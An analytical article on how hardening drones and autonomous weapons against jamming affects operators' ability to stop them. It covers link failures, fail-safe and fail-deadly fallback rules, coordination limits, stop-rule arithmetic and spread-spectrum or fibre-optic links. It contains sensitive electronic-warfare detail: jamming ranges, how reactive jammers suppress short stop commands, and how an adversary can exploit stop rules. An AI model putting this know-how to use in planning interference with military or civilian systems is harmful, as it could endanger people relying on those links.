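# Jamming resilience and controllability in autonomous systems: why hardening against interference can make a failing system harder to stop

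## Command links, jamming and what stopping a machine requires

Drones, driverless vehicles and a growing share of weapons work with nobody aboard, and the people responsible for them mostly keep in touch by radio. Radio contact sometimes fails by accident, and in war an enemy works hard to break it. Engineers have responded with jamming resilience, the ability of a machine to carry on its task when something blocks, fakes or cuts its signals. But radio is also how a distant operator halts a machine that has gone wrong. Features that keep the machine working can therefore reduce its controllability, meaning the ability of authorised people to halt or redirect it in time to limit harm. (Control theory has a separate, mathematical meaning for the word.)

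On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own drones, an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone had lost contact with its controllers in the United States and was heading for the border with Tajikistan. Repeated attempts to regain control failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), and as a last resort the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which fired a missile at the drone. The wreck hit a mountainside in remote northern Afghanistan. The official statement, U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), mentions no reports of civilian injuries.

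Fighters still shoot down stray drones. On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone, probably Ukrainian, that had crossed from Russian airspace into Estonia amid heavy Russian interference with radio and satellite navigation (Estonian Defence Forces, *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Both shootdowns required a fighter within range and some time to spare. The Air Force had that time in 2009 because the Reaper was only holding its course, and would have had much less if the drone had begun firing at the wrong targets.

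### What the link carries and how it fails

A drone's command link, its radio connection to its operators, runs in two directions. *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a textbook chapter on drone design, distinguishes the uplink, which carries the operator's commands for steering the aircraft and controlling its payload, from the downlink, which returns sensor images and data on the aircraft's condition. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that small drones' command links typically use 2.4 or 5.8 gigahertz. Video and status data often travel in the same bands, sometimes over one combined link. On an automated air taxi, which mostly flies itself, the uplink carries information such as flight-plan updates and contingency commands, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions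 for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026).

The two directions can fail separately. An attacker can jam only the control packets going up, according to the air-taxi survey. The operator could then still see live pictures from a machine that no longer receives commands. A US Predator carrying one Hellfire missile over Afghanistan had the opposite failure in July 2011. It lost its "return link", the transmission from the aircraft down to its crew, and the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* records it as lost and presumed crashed. A crew in that position may still be able to send commands but cannot directly see their effects.

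Jamming means transmitting radio noise so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal meant for it. The simplest jammers transmit continuously across a band. A reactive jammer transmits only when it detects a signal, which makes it harder to find, as Sharifi and colleagues point out. A stop command is any message meant to make a machine halt, abort, return or destroy itself. Reactive jamming would suit an attacker who wants to block one, since the command may be a single short burst in a long flight with little other radio traffic.

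Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as a fake satellite-navigation fix or a forged command. Civilian GPS signals carry no encryption, so an attacker can imitate them. Forged commands are potentially worse. According to the textbook chapter, a single forged command could crash a drone, deliver it to an enemy or turn it against a friendly target.

Link loss is the state in which a machine no longer receives its operator's signals. A jammer, a hill or a broken transmitter can cause it. These causes can be hard to tell apart from aboard the machine, so its makers must decide in advance whether it will hover, fly home, land or carry on. This programmed response is its fallback behaviour. A good spoof may never trigger it, because the link still appears to be working. The cause can remain in doubt long afterwards. Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone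 in 2011, and one textbook chapter attributes the capture to GPS spoofing on one page but describes it as unclear on another whether Iran used jamming or deception.

### Who can intervene

How much a lost link matters depends on what the human was doing with it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three kinds of human control:

- In semi-autonomous operation the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before it continues.
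- In supervised autonomous operation it keeps going unless a person steps in to halt it.
- In fully autonomous operation nobody can observe it and correct it in time.

Whether a machine is supervised or fully autonomous depends on its situation as well as its design. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which is fully autonomous while its owner is out but supervised if the owner can watch and adjust it by phone. Jamming can make a supervised drone fully autonomous if the drone loses its link and keeps attacking, regardless of how it is officially classified. Scharre calls a weapon fail-safe if after link loss it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and fail-deadly if it may choose new ones.

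A person in the loop does not guarantee good decisions. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile, and the operator approved the shot that killed its crew. Nine days later a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that campaign. Scharre nonetheless counts the Patriot as evidence for keeping a person able to stop the system, because the operators could regain control and halt it once they saw what it was doing, whereas a fully autonomous version might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft. That claim is hypothetical but plausible, because the mistake over the Tornado was of a kind that could easily recur.

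The supervised weapons in service when Scharre wrote were on ships, bases and vehicles, with their operators beside them. Operators sent commands by wire, which radio jamming could not block, and someone could physically disable the weapon as a last resort. The operator of a drone a hundred kilometres away has neither safeguard.

### Damage potential

Scharre measures the stakes by damage potential, the harm a failing machine could do before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on the inherent hazard (what the weapon does, to what kind of target and in what surroundings), the time from failure to correction, the speed of its attacks, the ammunition it carries and its geographic reach. If nobody can correct the machine, the harm ends only when it runs out of ammunition, fuel or targets, or finishes its task.

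Scharre compares several weapons that hunt enemy radars. They could share a seeker and a fault, such as mistaking civilian equipment for a military radar. The HARM, a missile that a pilot fires at a particular known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and searches a small area. The Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, but it has far longer to find a wrong one. Its operators may be unable to recall it, in which case they can only stop launching more. A hypothetical fully autonomous drone with several missiles and eight to 24 hours of endurance could repeat the error until its missiles ran out. If the drone had to radio for approval of each target, its operator could refuse the next shot.

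The argument is about how much damage a failure could do, not how often failures happen. Scharre grants that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control. The damage also depends on how many weapons share a flaw. Identical machines run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, whereas human mistakes tend to differ from one person to the next. Scharre therefore asks militaries to add up the damage potential of every such weapon operating at the same time.

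### The five steps of a stop

Of the five factors, jamming most directly changes the time from failure to correction. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) sets two conditions for controllability: the system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions. An unsafe system that cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions is in an "out of control state", and ISO/IEC lists communication interruption among the causes. Although the introduction states that a handover of control should ideally take place within a reasonable time, neither condition contains a deadline, so a machine could meet both and still halt too late.

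Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each part can fail in its own way: the information comes late, the decision-maker freezes, the action comes at the wrong moment. For a machine on the end of a radio link it helps to split the loop more finely, into five steps:

1. Someone notices that the machine is failing.
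2. Someone with the authority to stop it decides to do so.
3. That person sends the stop command.
4. The command arrives and the machine accepts it as genuine.
5. The machine obeys.

Scharre quotes an account from the Kosovo war in which a crew diverted a bomb with little time to spare. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an F-15E were steering the bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar, watching through a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left the weapons officer turned the bomb into an empty field. Noticing and deciding took about nine seconds, which left three for the command to reach the bomb and for the bomb to change course. If a jammer had blanked the video, the crew could not have seen the steeple.

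A made-up example shows what delay costs. A drone carries ten munitions. A fault makes it attack a wrong target at once and another every 30 seconds. Its operator needs 40 seconds to notice, 20 to decide and 5 to send the command. The command takes 2 seconds to arrive and pass the drone's checks, and the drone takes 8 to break off. If $T$ is the total delay, $\tau$ the interval between attacks and $M$ the number of munitions, the number of wrong attacks is

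$$N = \min\left(M,\ 1 + \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The delay here is 75 seconds, so the drone makes three wrong attacks. Changing one thing at a time gives the other rows.

| Case | Delay | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear link | 75 s | 3 |
| Jamming holds up the command for two more minutes | 195 s | 7 |
| Video fails and the operator takes three minutes to learn of the fault | 215 s | 8 |
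| Clear link, but the drone attacks every 10 seconds | 75 s | 8 |
| The command never arrives | no halt | 10 |

Two minutes of hesitation at step two would allow the same four extra attacks as two minutes of jamming at step four. A better radio doesn't help if the operator is looking elsewhere, and even a quick operator may not stop a fast machine in time. With a clear link, six drones with the same fault would make 18 wrong attacks even if one command stopped them all at once. If no command got through, they would make 60.

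The steps also have to succeed in sequence. If each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only about 77% of the time. Under jamming, however, the steps don't fail independently. Where video and commands share a link, one jammer can both keep the operator from noticing a problem and block the command to stop.

### What hardening does to the stop

Hardening a machine against interference can change this sequence for better or worse, depending on the method. Some methods protect the path a stop command takes. For example, a radio that hops between frequencies in a pattern the jammer does not know will carry a stop command as readily as a steering command.

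Some drones have no command link at all. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that on 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone aimed at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. Its software had picked the exact target, and the wreckage held an Nvidia computer but no radio antennas, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found another Russian model, the V2U, also lacks the communication parts an operator would need to control it. A drone with no receiver has no command link to jam, but its own side cannot call it back by radio either. Scharre considers cutting the link on purpose to stop hackers from getting in through it, but objects that they could still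 plant malicious software during maintenance and that operators would have given up any chance of retaking control after launch.

Another kind of hardening leaves the communication path open but makes the machine reject some of the commands it receives. Designers have good reason to add it, because an enemy who can forge a stop command can switch the machine off. It is meant to prevent false stops, which are halts that no authorised person wanted. But it may also cause more missed stops, in which an authorised person wanted a halt and the machine did not carry it out in time. A receiver that checks each message for forgery can discard a real stop command because its security code has expired. Control software that filters out sudden, unusual signals can also discard a real stop command, since an order to abandon a task halfway through is sudden and unusual.

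## The choice a machine must make when contact is lost

Under heavy jamming, no commands reach the machine, so its receiver doesn't even get a genuine stop command that it could wrongly discard. The software has to decide what to do based only on the absence of a signal.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Jammers, hills and broken transmitters can cut a drone off from its operator. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) also lists excessive range, misaligned antennas and unstable network connections. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) points out that friendly transmitters on a battlefield interfere with the link too.

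The operator's wishes are just as hard to infer. If the drone receives no commands, the operator may be satisfied with the flight and sending none, or may be urgently repeating a stop command that jamming blocks.

Engineers have tried to get more information out of the radio itself. In 2005 Xu, Trappe and colleagues built four kinds of jammer from small sensor radios and tested them on a sender and receiver 30 inches apart, in *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*. From 38.6 inches away, a reactive jammer let the sender transmit at least 99% of its packets, but none arrived intact, even when they were only seven bytes long. From 54 inches away, it stopped fewer than 1% of those short packets. These were weak radios on a bench, but the close-range result is a problem for anyone relying on a short stop command, because the operator's equipment could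 record the command as sent with no sign that the drone never received it.

No single measurement reliably revealed a jammer. The share of packets delivered could distinguish jamming from a crowded channel, but not from a radio that had moved away. Combining measurements worked better. If the received signal is strong but the packets are unreadable, jamming is a more likely cause than distance.

A careful jammer can avoid detection by imitating ordinary interference. Ba, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks*, model a drone that can measure only the quality of its link and must work out whether a nearby aircraft is a jammer or a harmless neighbour using the same frequencies. If the jammer sets its power to cause the same damage as a harmless neighbour would, the measurement doesn't help the drone tell them apart, so a drone that put the chance of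 a jammer at 20% beforehand should still put it at 20% afterwards.

Even a perfect jamming detector would not settle what a drone should do when it loses contact, because a jammed drone may be working properly or attacking the wrong people, and its operator may or may not be trying to stop it.

### The two generals problem

If the link works but is unreliable, no number of confirmations ("stop", "stopping", "understood") can make both sides certain that the stop will go ahead. Computer scientists have known this since the 1970s. The proof uses a story that Jim Gray put into its standard form in 1978. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either would lose if it attacked alone. Their generals can communicate only by a messenger,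 whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A can't tell whether it arrived, so A needs an acknowledgement. B sends one, but B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on. The proof that this never ends works backwards from the last message:

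1. Suppose some exchange of messages does work, and take the shortest one. It contains at least one message, since otherwise B would never hear of the plan.
2. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The generals always attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost.
4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and a shorter exchange would have worked. That contradicts step 1.

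Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, then B knows that A knows that B knows it. A guaranteed joint attack needs infinitely many of these layers.

Some stops require two sides to act together, when neither should act unless the other is certain to. For example, a drone may be firing on a trench to keep the soldiers in it down while friendly infantry wait to cross the open ground at noon. The infantry will cross only if the drone is certain to cease fire. The drone should cease fire only if the infantry are certain to cross, because a pause without a crossing would help the enemy. No number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain.

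Most stops are easier because the drone and operator don't have to act together. The drone can halt on the first valid command it receives, without waiting for a reply, and the operator can treat the drone as live until a confirmation arrives. The operator may still not know whether the drone has stopped, but this does little harm because, at worst, people keep clear of a drone that has already stopped.

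How much repetition can reduce the doubt depends on why messages go missing. Random losses are manageable. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) studies two parties who must agree on an answer in a fixed number of rounds, and *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir, 2026) gives the resulting error for a yes-or-no answer. If each message arrives with probability $s$ of at least one half, the lowest achievable chance of disagreement after $R$ rounds is $(1-s)^R$. With $s = 0.9$ and ten rounds, that is one in ten billion.

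An enemy who chooses which messages to destroy is much worse. For the generals' problem, *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) proves that no method using $R$ rounds of messages can reduce the worst-case chance of disagreement below $1/R$, even if the two sides use random numbers. Ten rounds leave a 10% chance, and a hundred leave 1%. A method from the 1990s reaches this limit. One side secretly rolls an $R$-sided die and includes the result in its messages. Each side counts the layers of knowledge it has built up and acts only if it knows the number on the die and its count is at least that high. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the enemy can make the sides disagree only by cutting the exchange at exactly the right layer. Because the enemy can't see the die, this works at most one time in $R$.

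If a jammer destroys every message, neither side acts, so they don't disagree. For a stop command, this means the machine keeps running. No protocol can help in that case, so designers have to decide beforehand what the machine will do when it loses contact.

### What an armed machine may do in silence

Civilian designers have made this choice in different ways. In 2012 a student project, George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures after link loss, which made it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what an aircraft would do. In one procedure, described in a draft page from a drone company's manual, the software waits 45 seconds for contact to return, then flies the drone home (Lamprecht, in *Uncrew C2 Loss*). Military designers had less guidance. Slides from a 2018 conference of the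 NDIA, a US defence-industry association, listed "fail safe autonomy" among the gaps for which no meaningful safety guidance or policy existed.

Scharre sorts the options for armed vehicles into three rules, adding a middle one, fail-dangerous, to the fail-safe and fail-deadly pair.

| Rule after link loss | Attack targets that people approved earlier | Use lethal force in self-defence | Attack newly found targets |
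|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No, only jamming or other non-lethal means | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, if limited and proportional | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these requires the machine to stop. A drone is called "fail-safe" here only because of who chose its target, so it still bombs the bridge on its target list even if a bus has since driven onto the bridge and the operator is trying to call off the attack.

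Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous rule might be justified, because an enemy could otherwise destroy a vehicle that has lost contact without meeting resistance. But the rule could also make a runaway vehicle harder to stop. If the Reaper that strayed in 2009 had been allowed to defend itself, it might have fired on the fighter sent to shoot it down.

Scharre is more doubtful about fail-deadly weapons, because people in nearby crewed vehicles could often still approve targets over short-range links that resist jamming. But Scharre expects that jamming may push militaries towards fail-deadly designs, and concedes in a footnote that such designs may sometimes carry less overall risk to friendly forces, an advantage that militaries should weigh against accidents, hacking and unforeseen situations.

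The footnote gives no example, but an uncrewed gun that protects a convoy from missiles would be one. Every incoming missile is a new target, so nobody can approve it in advance. If the gun held its fire whenever it lost its link, an enemy could jam the link and then attack the convoy. The concession is still narrow, because it concerns friendly forces. Civilians near the convoy would share the risk of the gun firing at a wrong target, but might not share the protection.

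### An illustrative rule for when to stop

Whether a silent machine should stop depends on how likely it is to be failing and on what each mistake would cost. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let

- $p$ be the chance that the silent machine is failing,
- $H$ the harm it does per minute if it is,
- $T$ the minutes it has left before it runs out of fuel, ammunition or time, and
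- $L$ the loss from ending a sound mission.

If the machine carries on, the expected harm is $pHT$. If it stops, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. Stopping is better when

$$pHT > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{L+HT}$$

If one lost mission counts as one unit of loss, $L = 1$. A failing machine that does 2 units of harm a minute and has 100 minutes left has $HT = 200$. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the machine should stop even if it is 99% likely to be working properly. If $T$ falls to 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%. A missile that flies for a few minutes can therefore continue at a higher probability of failure than a munition that circles for hours. Time limits on a machine's authority also raise the threshold by reducing $T$.

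Scharre's concession corresponds to a large $L$, which raises the threshold. If the loss from silencing the convoy's gun is 300 units and $HT$ is still 200, the gun should keep firing unless the probability that it is failing exceeds 60%.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- A failing machine does harm at a steady rate and achieves nothing useful.
- A sound machine does no unintended harm.
- Stopping takes effect at once and is itself harmless.
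- Nobody regains contact during the $T$ minutes.
- Only averages matter, and one scale can measure both failed missions and dead civilians.

People will disagree most about the last assumption, since the choice of scale largely decides the answer. The others are easier to relax. For example, stopping often does damage. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* describes a drone that loses its link behind a tall building, hovers there until its battery runs out, and crashes. If stopping does damage $C$ whether or not the machine was failing, the threshold becomes $(L+C)/(L+HT)$. With $C = 1$ in the first example, the threshold doubles to about 1%.

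Contact may also come back. In the first example, with $p$ at 2%, waiting 45 seconds, as in the procedure Lamprecht describes, adds about 0.03 units of expected harm, whereas ending the mission immediately results in 0.98 units. Waiting is better if contact has more than about a 3% chance of returning in that time. A drone passing behind a hill would usually meet that condition.

The hardest number to supply is $p$. Scharre recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman, during the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and its managers at 1 in 100,000. A threshold of 0.5% falls between the two. If people disagreed as widely about a silent drone, whether it stopped or carried on would depend on whose estimate was used, with the engineers' higher figure making it stop.

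Ba and colleagues reach a threshold of the same form for a less drastic decision, whether a drone should ask its partner to transmit at higher power. Without the penalty for using power and the gain in data rate, their threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed jammer.

### How much silence proves

Silence should change the estimate of $p$, by an amount that depends on how often sound machines fall silent. Let $f$ be the share of machines that fail, $a$ the chance that a failing machine goes silent and $b$ the chance that a sound one does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent machine is failing is

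$$p = \frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, silence doesn't change the probability of failure, so $p$ equals $f$. A fault that can break both the radio and the guidance raises $a$ above $b$, which makes silence evidence of failure.

Suppose 10 flights in 10,000 develop a fault, and 30% of those faults also disable the radio. Suppose also that other causes cut the link on 1% of flights without jamming and on 80% under heavy jamming.

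| Out of 10,000 flights | Clear air | Heavy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Failing machines that go silent | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Sound machines that go silent | 100 | 7,992 |
| Chance that a silent machine is failing | 3.0% | 0.11% |
| Better choice at a threshold of 0.5% | Stop | Carry on |

Ten machines still fail under jamming, so they are no safer. Without jamming, operators keep a link to about seven of the ten, and the rule stops the other three. Under jamming, operators can reach only one or two, and the rule keeps the rest running. Jamming therefore blocks the operator's stop command and also weakens the case for an automatic stop.

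The 30% is made up, but shared faults are a reasonable worry because an electrical fault can take out a radio and a flight computer together. A Washington Post investigation counted more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *War zones*, 2014). Link trouble occurred in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, and basic electrical malfunctions triggered many accidents, according to the version in the Daily Herald. The figures don't show how often one fault did both, because a lost link might have caused a crash or merely accompanied it.

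Scharre raises the worse possibility that an attacker could hack a weapon to fire at the wrong targets and also lock out its operators. Nearly every machine that failed this way would go silent, so $a$ would be close to 1.

Designers can improve the estimate by having the machine check for an ordinary explanation. Strong radio noise suggests jamming, and a mountain on the map may explain a weak signal. Either way, the silence is weak evidence of a fault. Silence under an open sky on a quiet frequency is more worrying, because it suggests a broken radio and perhaps a wider fault. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of cross-checking to find jammers. The check can fail if the fault has damaged the sensors it relies on, or if a jammer is trying to look like something else.

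### What the jammer gains

An enemy chooses when to jam and can take the machine's rule into account, but the 80% in the table is based on jamming that happens by chance, like bad weather.

If a machine is designed to stop when it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. For the drone in Lamprecht's manual page, 45 seconds of jamming would be enough to end the mission. A machine designed to continue avoids this problem, but its operator cannot stop it while the enemy is jamming.

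A stop rule can also encourage jamming, which undermines the case for the rule. Without jamming, the rule seemed worthwhile because it ended only 1% of sound missions. Suppose the enemy loses 0.2 units by jamming a flight, counting equipment and the risk of revealing the jammer's position, and gains whatever the drone's owner loses. The enemy gains nearly 1 unit from each jammed flight, so once it learns the rule, it does best by jamming every flight. The owner would then do better by letting drones continue when they lose contact. If the enemy responded by jamming less, lost contact would become rare and suspicious again, making the stop rule more attractive.

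Game theorists usually answer a cycle like this by choosing at random. If fewer than one in five silent machines stopped, picked at random, an enemy would lose more by jamming (0.2) than it gained. But then more than four in five of the failing machines that went silent would carry on. Random stopping probably wouldn't deter much jamming either, because an enemy would still want to block steering commands and video.

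Cross-checking gives the jammer a reason to disguise its jamming. In the model by Ba and colleagues, the jammer incurs a penalty when the drone responds, so it may do better by making its jamming look like harmless interference. If a machine carried on when it detected jamming but stopped when its radio seemed broken, the jammer would instead want to trigger a response, and would do so by making the jamming look like a broken radio.

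If a machine continues its mission after losing contact, an enemy can't end the mission by jamming its link, but can still use a jammer to block a stop command. If a drone began firing on its owner's troops, the enemy would have a strong reason to start jamming then, so that the owner couldn't stop it.

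## Making the radio link harder to jam

Engineers can make a stop command harder to block by strengthening the radio link. Encryption hides what a message means, but an enemy can jam an encrypted signal as easily as any other, according to *EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy course text. Whether a command gets through depends on how strong its signal is compared with the jamming at the receiver.

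### How close the jammer has to come

In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose an operator at distance $d$ from a drone transmits with power $P_S$, and a jammer transmits with power $P_J$. The receiver needs the signal to be $q$ times as strong as the jamming, and the design of the radio gives the signal an advantage of $G$. The jammer can then block the link from any distance up to

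$$r = d\sqrt{\frac{P_J}{P_S}\cdot\frac{q}{G}}$$

The simplest way to shrink the jamming range $r$ is to raise the transmitter power $P_S$. With ten times the power, the jammer must be about 3.2 times closer. Raising power is easier for commands than for video, because the operator's transmitter can run off a vehicle or generator, while the drone's depends on a battery.

A relay shortens $d$. If a relay hovers 1 km from the drone and the operator is 10 km away, a jammer has to come ten times closer to the drone than it would without the relay. In *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), the drone commander of Ukraine's Azov brigade, call sign Yas, says the unit lands a repeater on the roof of a building, then flies a second drone inside and still gets a very good picture. But the command now has to get through both hops, and if several drones share a relay, an enemy who shoots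 it down cuts off the stop command to all of them.

A directional antenna picks up signals mainly from one side, so less of the jamming gets in. If it lets in a hundredth as much, the jammer has to come ten times closer to have the same effect. Directional antennas also tend to protect commands better than video. When a drone flies towards the enemy, its antenna, which receives the commands, points back at the operator and away from jammers ahead. The operator's antenna, which receives the video, points at the drone and so at any jammers beyond it. The advantage disappears if a jammer gets between the drone and its operator.

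### Spreading the signal

The remaining term, $G$, comes from spreading the signal over a much wider band than the message needs. One method is direct-sequence spreading:

1. Both radios hold the same secret code, a fast, random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s known as chips.
2. The sender multiplies each bit of the message by many chips, which spreads the signal thinly across the band.
3. The receiver multiplies whatever arrives by the same chips, in step with the sender. Each chip cancels itself out, since $(+1)^2$ and $(-1)^2$ both equal 1, and the pieces of the bit add up.
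4. The jamming doesn't match the code, so the same multiplication scatters it across the band and most of it averages away.

The resulting advantage is the processing gain:

$$G = \frac{\text{spread bandwidth}}{\text{data rate}}$$

Engineers usually state this gain in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. USAFA puts typical systems at 10 to 60 dB. With 1,000 chips per bit, for example, the gain is 30 dB, so a jammer that is 20 dB (100 times) stronger than the signal at the antenna would be 10 dB weaker after the receiver has applied the code. Not all of the gain is available for resisting jamming. The textbook extract in GlobalSpec's *EW 102* defines the jamming margin as the gain minus both the losses in the equipment and the signal-to-noise ratio the receiver needs.

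In frequency hopping, the two radios jump together between channels in an order set by a shared secret. A jammer that doesn't know the order has to divide its power among all the channels or concentrate on some and miss the rest. If it completely blocked 90 channels out of 100, a video stream would lose 90% of its data. But if the operator repeats a short stop command on 50 random hops, the chance that at least one copy arrives is about 99.5%. At 100 hops a second, fifty hops take half a second.

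If a radio hops between channels slowly, a reactive jammer may still find the new channel and jam it before the message ends. Ira Hughes of the radio maker Doodle Labs, quoted in *Jam Wars* (Tuddenham, 2026), recommends random hopping patterns and fast switching for this reason.

### A slow channel for the stop command

Processing gain is bandwidth divided by data rate, so a radio that sends fewer bits per second is harder to jam, even with no extra power or bandwidth. A link that spreads 50 kbit/s over 10 MHz has a gain of 200, or 23 dB. (Scharre told Atherton that developers in DARPA's CODE drone programme were to count on no more than 50 kbit/s.) A separate stop channel that sends 50 bit/s over the same band has a gain of 200,000, or 53 dB. The extra 30 dB is a factor of 1,000, so in open space the jammer has to come $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, times closer.

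The table applies the formula to a jammer twice as powerful as the transmitter, with the drone 10 km from its operator and $q = 10$. The video rate is an assumption. Distances are from the jammer to the receiving radio.

| Channel | Data rate | Gain | Jammer can block it from | Time to send 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 5 Mbit/s | 3 dB | 32 km | 0.04 ms |
| Low-resolution snapshots | 50 kbit/s | 23 dB | 3.2 km | 4 ms |
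| Stop channel | 50 bit/s | 53 dB | 100 m | 4 s |

A stop command can therefore get through much stronger jamming than video can. The order could be a single bit, with the rest of the message identifying the drone and showing that the command is genuine.

Sending the command slowly delays it. A four-second delay would make little difference to a drone that attacks every 30 seconds, but the F-15E crew who steered their bomb away from a church in 1999 had only three seconds left. A radio could avoid some of this delay by sending the command at full speed first, then repeating it slowly in case the fast copy doesn't arrive.

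A stop channel also doesn't help the operator notice a failure. A slow downlink could help a little, since 200 bits are enough to report a drone's position, its remaining ammunition and whether it has just fired, though not to send a picture of what it fired at.

### What limits a hardened link

The 100 metres in the table is optimistic. At that distance the jamming reaches the drone 20,000 times stronger than the operator's signal. The receiver has to amplify both together before it can apply the code, and it loses the processing gain if the jamming overloads the amplifier.

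Terrain can cancel the gain too. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, allows a margin of 10 to 30 dB for fading in cities. If the operator's signal faded by 30 dB while the jammer had a clear view of the drone, the stop channel would lose its whole advantage over the 50 kbit/s link. Near the ground, signal power can also fall faster than the square of the distance. If it fell with the fourth power, the jammer would have to be only 5.6 times closer to overcome the extra 30 dB.

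A radio link with high processing gain can still be easy to jam. The civilian GPS signal carries data at 50 bit/s and has a processing gain of about 20,000, but it comes from satellites 20,000 km away and is weaker than the receiver's own noise when it arrives, so even a small jammer can block it.

A strong transmission can also reveal the operator's position. In RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024), the analyst Noah Sylvia explains that a drone without a radio transmitter emits no signal that others could use to track it or its operator. Spreading a signal can make it harder to find by putting it below the background noise. But an operator who uses 30 dB of gain to cut power a thousandfold and hide the signal no longer has that gain to resist jamming. The operator of a stop channel can avoid detection by staying silent until an emergency, but then has no regular traffic to show that the channel still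 works.

### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by not using radio. It carries a spool of hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. In *Fiber Optic Drones*, Braszko (2025) explains for the US Army that the fibre carries commands one way and video the other. A jammer can't affect the light inside the fibre, so the picture stays clear and the operator can more easily notice a wrong target.

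The fibre-optic spool weighs more than a kilogram, and most units fly 15 to 25 km with one, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 km. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company was selling 70 to 100 km reels in Russia by November 2026. A longer cable adds weight, which can slow the drone and reduce the explosives it can carry.

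Estimates of how common these drones are vary widely. Yas put them at under 5% of the Azov unit's drones in May 2025, mainly because good ones were hard to get. That autumn, one Ukrainian platoon commander estimated that Russia used them for 20–30% of sorties in his unit's area, while a spokeswoman for another brigade guessed half or slightly less (UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*). In January 2026, a Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up at most 15% of drones along the whole front. By September, they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026). These figures cover different forces, so they don't form a single trend.

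Russia is extending fibre-optic guidance to small fixed-wing aircraft. In November 2026 it stepped up its use of fibre-guided Molniya drones with a range of up to 30 km, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). A fibre shortage may slow the spread, at least for Ukraine. Data centres also need fibre, and one Ukrainian manufacturer has reported a tenfold price rise (Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*).

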